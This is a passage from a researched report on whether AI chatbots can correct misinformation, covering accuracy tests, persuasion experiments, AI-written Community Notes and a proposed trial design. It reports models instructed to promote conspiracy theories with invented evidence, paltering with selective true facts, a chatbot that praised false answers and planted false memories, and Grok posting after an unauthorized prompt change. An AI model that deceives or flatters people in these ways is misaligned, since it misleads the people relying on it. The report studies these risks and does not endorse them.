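| Harm of a wrong verdict (h/b) | Average effect at 75% accuracy | Average effect at 95% accuracy | Accuracy needed to break even |
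|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 10 | −1.75 | 0.45 | 91% |
| 19 | −4.00 | 0 | 95% |

The ratio h/b varies with the claim. Few people would live differently after changing their mind about the moon landing, so a wrong correction about it does little harm. The rumour about expired measles vaccine at a Nigerian clinic is more serious. If it is false, correcting it might persuade parents to vaccinate a child they would otherwise have kept at home. If it is true, a wrong correction would send children for injections that may not protect them, and parents who found out might distrust the clinic for years.

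When corrections last longer, right ones do more good and wrong ones do more harm. If both fade at the same rate, making them last twice as long doubles the average effect, but a corrector that is harmful on average stays harmful.

Accuracy also depends on which claims people ask about. A chatbot that called everything false would get a perfect score on a list of myths, even though it couldn't tell true claims from false ones. ChatGPT 3.5 came close to this in an experiment with headlines by DeVerna and colleagues, and its mistakes misled readers.

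### How accurate chatbots are on new claims

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in mid-July 2026. The researchers wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). They put all 30 questions to six chatbots that could search the web: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. All six pointed out the error when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

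On average, the chatbots rejected the false story about three quarters of the time. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's summaries rejected it most of the time, Microsoft Bing's usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. NPR also cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries.

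NPR counted an answer as a success only if it began correctly, analysed the claim or its source accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion. The remaining quarter of answers therefore includes muddled ones as well as complete failures. When the researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to a magazine that had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

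A muddled answer may do little harm. If 10 of every 25 unsuccessful answers had no effect on belief, the ratio of right answers to harmful ones would be five to one instead of three to one. But the test included only false stories, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbots would cast doubt on true ones. It was also in English, and NewsGuard has found that chatbots repeat false claims more often in Mandarin. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

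People who don't ask a chatbot may search the web instead, which is not always safer. NPR found that the first page of ordinary search results left a false story completely unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries did.

#### When chatbots stopped declining to answer

Chatbots' success rate can rise even as they give more harmful answers. The Decoder reported on NewsGuard's audits of ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. Over that year, the share of answers containing false information rose from 18% to 35%, while the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. That leaves 51% of responses rejecting the false claim in 2024 and 65% in 2025.

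The chatbots had become better at rejecting false claims, but they gave only 1.9 right answers for every wrong one, down from 2.8. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, their average effect went from positive to negative. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to AI companies giving the chatbots web access and updating them to answer more questions. The 2026 test covered fewer chatbots and different stories, but it suggests the ratio has since risen to at least 3.

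#### Before and after a fact-check appears

In February 2026, Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims just before it published fact-checks of those claims. It found 39 major errors in the first five months. It does not give the total number of answers, so readers cannot calculate an error rate to compare with NPR's.

Many of the errors involved pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok also described a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Models sometimes rejected real material too, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed genuine footage of a market fire as AI-generated.

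OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface and had supplied links to social media posts rather than the images. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the check doesn't show how Gemini would have answered before they were published.

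When Full Fact repeated its questions after publication, some answers had improved. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture now rejected it, and some correct answers cited Full Fact's own articles. But two Gemini models still accepted a fake picture of Earth supposedly taken on the Artemis II moon mission, and Grok corrected a false statement about Zohran Mamdani but wrongly denied that he was mayor of New York.

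Chatbots thus depend partly on human fact-checkers to get new claims right. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, who led the Olympics study described earlier, has also found that AI tools make more mistakes when there are many dubious sources and few reliable ones. An organisation that replaced its fact-checkers with a chatbot would remove some of the evidence the chatbot needs.

### Why the conspiracy dialogues scored 99.2%

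These results look much worse than those from the 2024 conspiracy experiments, in which a professional fact-checker judged 99.2% of a sample of GPT-4 Turbo's claims to be true. Part of the gap exists because the 99.2% refers to individual statements, such as one about the temperature at which steel weakens, while NPR's 75% refers to whole answers that reached the right verdict. GPT-4 Turbo also didn't have to reach a verdict, because the researchers had instructed it to argue against the theory.

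The age of the claims probably explains much of the rest. Models have learned from decades of published answers to the best-known conspiracy theories, while new rumours spread before anyone has investigated them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues report that within a week of the first attempt on Donald Trump's life, half of a representative sample of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11% believed it.

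A model can avoid a wrong verdict by explaining that too little is known to support the rumour, as Gemini did in the Trump dialogues. Those dialogues had a smaller effect than usual, but a mistaken verdict should also do less harm.

### When a model argues for the false side

The harm of a wrong correction depends on how easily a model can persuade people of something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 on the 0–100 scale. The researchers then instructed a model to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments they allowed it to invent evidence.

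With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. Chance could easily explain the difference in size. So for people who start out undecided, a wrong argument can change belief about as much as a right one. If the two also had equally serious consequences and lasted equally long, h/b would be about 1 and a chatbot would need to be right just over half the time.

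The researchers instructed these models to mislead, and a chatbot that misjudges a claim by accident might argue less forcefully. They also had no control group that chatted about an unrelated topic. If belief would have drifted down by a point anyway, the model's true effects would have been 12.9 points upward and 11.9 points downward.

On some measures, the model had more effect when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points when the model argued against it. That share rose by at most 9 points when the model argued for the theory, and the rise was not statistically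 significant for any model. People may hesitate to publicly repeat something they only half believe, which would limit how far a chatbot's errors spread.

#### Whether people notice

People in these conversations gave little sign of noticing that the model was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it supported the theory than when it opposed it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found something similar in their political conversations, where the share of inaccurate claims in each had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

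*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps making mistakes. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a model. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

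When the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation, people followed the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-right model persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. The researchers had chosen questions that people find hard, so participants had little knowledge to help them catch an error. People asking about an unfamiliar rumour are in a similar position, and they may never learn whether the chatbot was right.

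#### Reversing the damage

After the AI had argued for a theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants that it might have used false information. Each of these participants then had a second conversation, in which a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the first. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, belief in the theory fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its level before the first conversation.

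The experiment shows that people can give up a false belief they have just acquired from a model, but the conditions were unusually good. The correction came within minutes, and the second model had a transcript of everything the first had claimed. Outside an experiment, someone would first have to discover that an answer was wrong and then find the people who had received it. The correction's effect might also fade before the false belief did, and the researchers did not contact participants again to check.

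#### Instructing the model to be accurate

Preventing the error also worked well. In the third experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Arguments for the theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguments against it still lowered belief by 11.0. In 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to support the theory, it did not, and often argued against it instead. Even when it did support the theory, it raised belief by about a third less than without the instruction.

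The remaining effect came mostly from true statements. Only about 6% of the model's supporting claims were clearly false, but it could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that would have explained them. Because of this practice, called paltering, a high accuracy score for individual statements, such as the 99.2% in the conspiracy experiments, does not guarantee that the overall conclusion is right.

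The fourth experiment tested four newer models with their ordinary safeguards in place. When the researchers told them to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions. Developers have released newer models since, so the result is a poor guide to which chatbot is safest now.

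### Whether more persuasive models are less accurate

An organisation that tries to make a chatbot as persuasive as possible may also make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims that other models had made in political conversations. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to lower that figure.

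The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, made conversations 27% more persuasive than a simple instruction to persuade. But with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, only 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

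The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. In the conditions they tested, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16%. A participant would therefore receive between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

False claims do not seem to be what makes these models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell but its persuasiveness did not change significantly. More persuasive models make more claims, and more of those claims are wrong, but the researchers found no sign that extra errors increased persuasiveness when the number of claims was the same.

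The conspiracy experiments support the same conclusion, since instructing GPT-4o to be accurate barely weakened its arguments against false theories. There is plenty of sound evidence against most such theories. A model that must keep supplying facts for one side of a political question may run out of good ones sooner, and so could a model correcting a rumour that nobody has investigated.

### Whether planted beliefs last

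No known experiment has spent months tracking false beliefs planted by a chatbot and comparing them with corrections. The closest evidence concerns memory and covers only a week. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of a shop robbery. Some of them then answered a chatbot's questions, five of which implied something false, such as that the robbers had arrived by car. When people accepted a false detail, the chatbot praised their answer and elaborated on it.

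Right afterwards, people who had talked to this chatbot had false memories on 36.4% of the five points. A week later the figure was 36.8%, and the researchers conclude that the number of false memories stayed constant. But in the control group the figure rose from 10.8% to 20.4%. The chatbot's effect, measured as the difference between the groups, therefore shrank from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4, so 64% of it remained. With about 50 people per group, a rough 95% interval for the remaining effect runs from 7 to 26 percentage points.

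Ecker and colleagues found almost the same retention, 63%, a week after correcting obscure false claims. The match is partly coincidence, because one experiment measured memories of a video and the other measured belief in claims. But the two results give no reason to think falsehoods from a chatbot fade faster than corrections do.

The two studies of political persuasion could provide better evidence. Both teams rated the accuracy of the models' claims and contacted some participants again, so they could compare how much of the effect lasted after accurate and inaccurate conversations. A direct test is harder to justify because it would leave people misinformed for weeks. Researchers could instead plant harmless errors, such as wrong answers to the kind of physics puzzles Jones and colleagues used, and reveal the right answers after two months.

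If corrections fade mainly because people forget them, wrong ones should fade about as fast as right ones, and h/b would stay the same over time. What people hear afterwards could change that. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a major news event will probably come across accurate reports within days. If a wrong answer supports a popular myth, the person may believe it more strongly each time they hear the myth again. If a chatbot wrongly reassures parents about a single clinic, they may never hear anything that would lead them to question it.

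## Deciding whether to deploy a chatbot as a corrector, and testing it

Language models already correct people outside experiments, most visibly on the social network X. Data from X show how many people an automated corrector reaches and how often it makes mistakes, but include almost nothing on how long its corrections last. A health agency, platform or fact-checking organisation therefore has to base its plans on the experiments and then test its own system.

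### What is already running

X users can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether it is true, and Grok replies in public. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025. About 18% were requests to verify something. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, so most answers reached few people besides the one who asked. About 77% of users appeared in the sample only once. The study sampled exchanges rather than following people, so some of these users must have used Grok at other times too, but heavy use seems to have been rare.

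Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Grok usually answered within about a minute. Of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict, it rated 51% true. Only 30% of its answers named or linked to a source, and most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches.

Grok disagrees with professional fact-checkers about as often as they disagree with one another. Wack and Warren cite a newer version of the study by Renault and colleagues, in which three fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Many of the posts people ask about apparently have no simple verdict.

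Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks by language models made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. This is the best evidence that these fact-checks change people's minds, but the paper's summary doesn't mention a follow-up survey to test whether the change lasted.

#### AI-written Community Notes

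X also displays Community Notes, short corrections with sources that appear under misleading posts. Volunteers propose and rate notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to propose notes too. The notes are static messages because every reader sees the same text.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that a single AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes displayed on X in June 2026. The researchers work for SpaceXAI, which built the system. By September 2026, X was displaying 86% more notes per day than a year earlier.

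Whether AI notes do better than human ones depends on how they are compared. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X displayed 18% of AI notes and 9% of human ones between September 2025 and March 2026. But AI writers could choose only from posts that other users had already questioned, where a note was more likely to succeed. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), the field test of 1,614 AI notes mentioned earlier, compared AI and human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

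Notes can slow the spread of a post. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. But notes often come too late, after about 80% of the activity on a post, according to research summarised in *Needs More Ratings* (2026). For 91% of posts with a proposed note, X never displays one. These studies measure sharing and visibility, and a search in early December 2026 found no published study that measured what readers of AI-written notes believed two months later.

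#### Fact-checkers' own bots

Fact-checking organisations run smaller services, such as the Indian WhatsApp tiplines described earlier. A bot that sends only published articles can't invent a verdict, but it can pick the wrong article and can't answer a claim that no article covers. The same search found no trial that measured how much such a bot changes beliefs. The closest evidence is the South African WhatsApp experiment with Africa Check, but its participants did not ask about claims of their own.

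### What models take from human fact-checkers

An agency thinking of replacing fact-checkers with chatbots should consider that chatbots cite fact-checkers' work. R Street Institute lists Reuters, Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact among the most common sources in AI-written notes. Li and Bakker's system cited Snopes in 3.9% of its notes, compared with 0.7% of human notes. Human writers also rely on fact-checkers. The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es found that fact-checkers' articles were the third most cited source in Community Notes in 2024, and that notes linking to them were more likely to win agreement among raters.

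Web search does not remove this dependence. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. They concluded that even models that could reason at length and search the web needed evidence selected for them to be reliable. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, which is harder than telling true from false, so a low score does not mean a chatbot usually misleads people.

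In some languages, a model may have only one fact-checking organisation to draw on. Factnameh is the only Persian-language fact-checker that has signed the IFCN code. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), it published 92 fact-checks and investigations between 28 February and 8 April 2026, during the war in Iran, and Grok cited it in some of its accurate answers. If Factnameh closed, Grok would have less evidence to draw on when a Persian speaker asked about a new video.

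Platforms have already reduced their support for professional fact-checking. In 2022, X dismissed many of the staff who did this work, as Columbia Journalism Review recounts, and Meta has ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States. If the decline continues, chatbot answers about new and local claims would suffer first, while answers about old myths should suffer least because the existing fact-checks will stay online.

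For example, suppose a model is right about 90% of fact-checked claims and 60% of the rest. If fact-checkers cover half of the claims people ask about, the model is right 75% of the time. If they cover a fifth, it is right 66% of the time, and the number of right answers for every wrong one falls from 3 to about 1.9. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, this drop changes the average effect from positive to slightly negative.

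Better models may do more of the original research themselves, which would reduce the decline. Current models can already read official statistics and court records, but they are less able to ring a clinic or find the person who filmed a video. Researchers would also find it harder to notice a loss of accuracy, because they measure accuracy against fact-checkers' verdicts. An agency that plans to rely on a chatbot for years should therefore include payment for human fact-checking in the chatbot's running costs.

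### Choosing the claims and the audience

The safest false claims to start with are older ones that a professional has already checked. Dialogues had about half their usual effect on beliefs about very recent events, and models make more mistakes when reliable reports are scarce. AFP's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) describes people who turned to chatbots during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan and received more falsehoods. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports similar problems a month later, when an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport drew over 6.8 million views.

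The argument for having a chatbot cover breaking news is that people need corrections most while a rumour is spreading. An agency can meet part of that need by having the chatbot state what is known, link to official updates and withhold any verdict until a person has approved it. The subject also matters, because in Li and Bakker's test AI notes had their largest advantage over human ones on health and conspiracy theories, and little or none on posts about AI-generated content.

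An agency should then estimate how many people who hold the false belief will use the chatbot. For example, if 60% of the parents it contacts read an article that leaves their belief 2 points lower after two months, the average fall across all the parents is 1.2 points. If 3% open a chatbot that leaves their belief 9 points lower, the average fall is 0.27 points. About 13% of the parents would have to use the chatbot for it to match the article. Use was far higher in the Chinese HPV trial, where parents received regular reminders.

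People who ask a chatbot whether something is true may already doubt it, and the even split in Grok's verdicts suggests that what they doubt is often accurate. A system that can only debunk would fail these users. Professional fact-checkers could help by confirming more true claims, since only 8% of the verdicts in a large collection that Wack and Warren analysed were "true". Community Notes is more limited, because X does not display notes saying that a post is accurate.

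### Choosing the format, the name and the evidence

A single tailored message is a sensible default, since it had most of the initial effect of a dialogue in *Just the Facts* and an editor can read it before it goes out. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) also found a benefit from one message. Its 1,265 participants rated political statements, read three responses and rated the statements again. When one of the three responses came from a model that tailored accurate information to the participant, ratings moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 points when all three came from other participants. The researchers measured this immediately, so a dialogue may still work better after two months. A dialogue is also better when people have follow-up questions that an editor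 can't predict.

The message should be labelled truthfully, and people's response to the label can depend on which model it names. Renault and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them, but not when they knew Perplexity had. An agency that needs to reach both parties should avoid a product that one of them distrusts. If an editor has approved the text, the organisation can honestly publish it under its own name and disclose that it used a model, though its name will help only among people who trust it.

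The chatbot should take its evidence from a collection that the organisation controls. This can include the organisation's own fact-checks, those of other IFCN signatories and official data, with every item dated. Li and Bakker separated the search for evidence from the writing, which lets an editor see whether a mistake came from a bad source or from the model misusing a good one. Every answer should link to the passage that supports it.

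### Reminding people, declining and handing over

In both trials that measured the effect of corrections three times, much of it disappeared in the first 10 to 15 days. An organisation with permission to contact users again should therefore send the first accuracy reminder within a week. It should withhold the reminder from a random group of users to test whether reminders make any difference after two months.

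The chatbot also needs rules for when not to answer. Li and Bakker's system wrote no note for 29% of the posts it received because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and none for another 7% because it had too little evidence. Even so, people called its notes unnecessary in 37% of critical ratings, compared with 26% for human notes. The system had often mistaken a joke or an opinion for a factual claim.

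A chatbot should decline to answer when its sources don't address the claim or contradict each other. It should pass the question to a person when the answer depends on a local fact, as with the rumour about expired measles vaccine, or when someone may act on the answer immediately and be harmed. This works only if someone is available to reply. If staff can answer 50 questions a day and the organisation expects the chatbot to pass on 10% of them, the service can handle at most 500 questions a day.

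### The missing trial, designed

The following design would provide the missing comparison between an AI dialogue and a professional fact-check, and show whether the organisation needs a dialogue.

Researchers start with perhaps a dozen false claims that a fact-checking organisation has covered. Adults rate all of them from 0 to 100. For each person, the researchers pick one claim at random from those the person rated 50 or higher. Picking the highest rating would cause more regression to the mean. Everyone then writes down their reasons for the belief, so that this step cannot favour one group, and the researchers randomly assign them to one of four groups:

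- a professional fact-check, exactly as published
- an AI dialogue, in which the person can reply
- an AI static message, one reply tailored to the person's reasons
- a control group, which has an unrelated chat with the same model

The model should run as it would after launch, with the same sources and the same option to decline, and nobody should tell it that the claim is false. All four groups rate the claim immediately, after two weeks and after two months. They also rate several true statements on the same subjects, to show whether they have become better at telling true claims from false ones. The control group receives the fact-check after the last survey.

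#### How many people it needs

The main question is whether the dialogue's remaining effect after two months is at least about as large as the fact-check's. Researchers can answer it with a non-inferiority test, which rules out the possibility that the dialogue is worse by more than a chosen margin. Each group in the comparison needs

n = 2 × SD² × (z₁ + z₂)² / margin²

people at the follow-up. SD is the standard deviation of the ratings, here 25 points. The value of z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the dialogue good enough, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of success if the two corrections are in fact equally good. With a margin of 3 points,

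n = 2 × 625 × 6.18 / 9 ≈ 859

If 25% of participants drop out, the researchers must recruit about 1,146 people for each group (859 / 0.75). Four groups of that size make 4,584 people, fewer than the 5,432 in the election experiment by Linegar and colleagues. But everyone in this trial must believe one of the claims. If 40% of adults do, the researchers have to screen about 11,500 people.

The margin has a large influence on the cost.

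| Margin (points of 100) | People per group at follow-up | Recruited per group, with 25% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,933 | 2,578 |
| 3 | 859 | 1,146 |
| 5 | 310 | 414 |

These figures assume that the two corrections are equally good. If the dialogue is actually 1 point worse, only 2 points of a 3-point margin remain, and the trial needs the 1,933 people in the first row. Adjusting for people's first ratings reduces the number required. If the first and last ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the number falls by a quarter, from 859 to about 644.

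#### Reading the result

Suppose that after two months, belief is 8 points lower among people who read the fact-check than in the control group, and 9 points lower among people who had the dialogue. With 859 people in each group, the 90% confidence interval for the dialogue's 1-point lead runs from −1 to 3. The whole interval lies above −3, so the dialogue passes the test, but the trial has not shown that it is better. If the dialogue were instead 1.5 points behind the fact-check, the interval would run from −3.5 to 0.5, and the dialogue would fail the test even though it might be just as good. The dialogue's true lead would have to be about 3.4 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of showing that it is better at the usual 5% significance level.

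A pass means little if the fact-check's effect has mostly faded. If only 2 points of that effect remain, a dialogue with no effect would be just 2 points worse, which is within the margin. The researchers should therefore also require the dialogue to beat the control group.

People who barely read or chat also make the test easier to pass, because they make the groups look more alike. The main analysis should include everyone in the group they were assigned to, and a second should include only those who finished their article or conversation. The organisation should count the dialogue as having passed only if it passes in both analyses.

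The static message may matter most for the final decision, because if it does about as well as the dialogue, the organisation can choose it and have a person check each text. The researchers should also report retention for each group, although its interval will be wide unless the initial effects are large.

### Objections to a machine as arbiter of truth

#### Too much influence in one place

A single model can give millions of people the same mistake, whereas fact-checking organisations have different editors who make different mistakes. Whoever controls the model's instructions can also change all of its answers at once. In 2025, Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked, which its developer, xAI, blamed on an "unauthorized modification". IFCN director Angie Holan told AFP that assistants can give biased answers after people change their instructions.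 In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, a model could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it could lower it, which shows how much damage such a change could do.

Defenders of Community Notes reply that people still decide which notes X displays. Miller and colleagues add that SpaceXAI has published the Community Writer's code and that the system follows the same rules as other AI writers. Human rating is a safeguard against bad notes, but raters can only choose among the notes proposed. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, every proposed note came from AI. Influence was already concentrated before AI arrived. According to Indicator, the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of the helpful notes in 2024. Those authors were many separate people, whereas Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote half of the visible notes in the first three weeks of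 May 2026.

A private chatbot has no raters, so the objection applies more strongly to it. An agency can partly answer the objection by publishing the chatbot's instructions, recording every change to them and letting outsiders test the chatbot. Full Fact is building a public benchmark for independent tests of leading models. Using several models would also reduce the risk of one shared mistake, but the models may rate the same post differently. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to a post only 53% of the time, and their users already differ by party.

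#### Dependence

People who can always ask a chatbot may stop checking claims for themselves. The small month-long experiment in which unaided judgement got worse gives this worry some support. Everyone depends on others for most of what they know, and relying on a chatbot is no worse than relying on a newspaper if both are accurate and people can tell when the chatbot is wrong. Without a source, they have no way to tell. A chatbot could ask users for their own judgement before it replies, but nobody has shown that this keeps their unaided judgement from getting worse.

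Volunteers and institutions may become dependent too. If human note writers give up because AI is faster, nobody will be left to cover what AI misses. The data so far don't show this. R Street Institute found that human writers produced about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew, but its data end in March 2026, before AI wrote most of the displayed notes.

#### Consent to being persuaded

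Someone who asks whether a post is true has asked for information, and may not have agreed to a conversation designed to change their mind. This is a more serious problem when the system uses personal facts they did not offer. Proma and colleagues' model predicted each participant's preferred news sources and style of argument from personal data. Participants had agreed that they might meet a bot, but only 51% of those who met one said afterwards that they had. The researchers recommend asking for permission, naming sources, auditing the system regularly and limiting persuasive framing.

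Fact-checkers also want to change minds, so a chatbot's aim of doing so can't be a problem by itself. People can reasonably expect to know about that aim, to be able to leave, and to have the system use only what they choose to tell it. Meeting these expectations may not make the chatbot much less effective. *Just the Facts* found that a model told to inform people did about as well as one told to persuade them, although the experiment could have missed a modest drop in effectiveness. An agency can therefore tell its chatbot to inform people and say so on the first screen.

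### Signs that a deployment is failing

The organisation should keep a randomly chosen group of users, perhaps one in ten, who receive the published article instead of the chatbot, and survey both groups after two weeks and two months. A person should also check a random sample of answers every month in each language. With 200 answers and an accuracy of 95%, the margin of error is about 3 points. These are reasons to pause the service or restrict it to fewer claims:

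- In the sample, there are too few right answers for every wrong one, given the harm a mistake would do on that subject. A good average can hide a bad result in one language.
- Users believe false claims less but also believe true ones less, so their discernment has not improved.
- The chatbot changes its verdict when someone rewords the question or asks again the next day, although no new evidence has appeared.
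- Links lead to pages that do not support the answer, or the newest fact-check in the collection is months old.
- Most users already doubted the claim, or those who believe it leave after the first reply.
- After two months, users are no better informed than people who received only the article.
- Questions passed to staff wait for days, or staff have started approving messages without reading them.
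- Supporters of one party have stopped using the service.

The organisation should write down its limits for each of these before launch and name a person who can switch the chatbot off. After launch, the team will be able to point to rising user numbers, but these don't measure whether anyone's beliefs have become more accurate.
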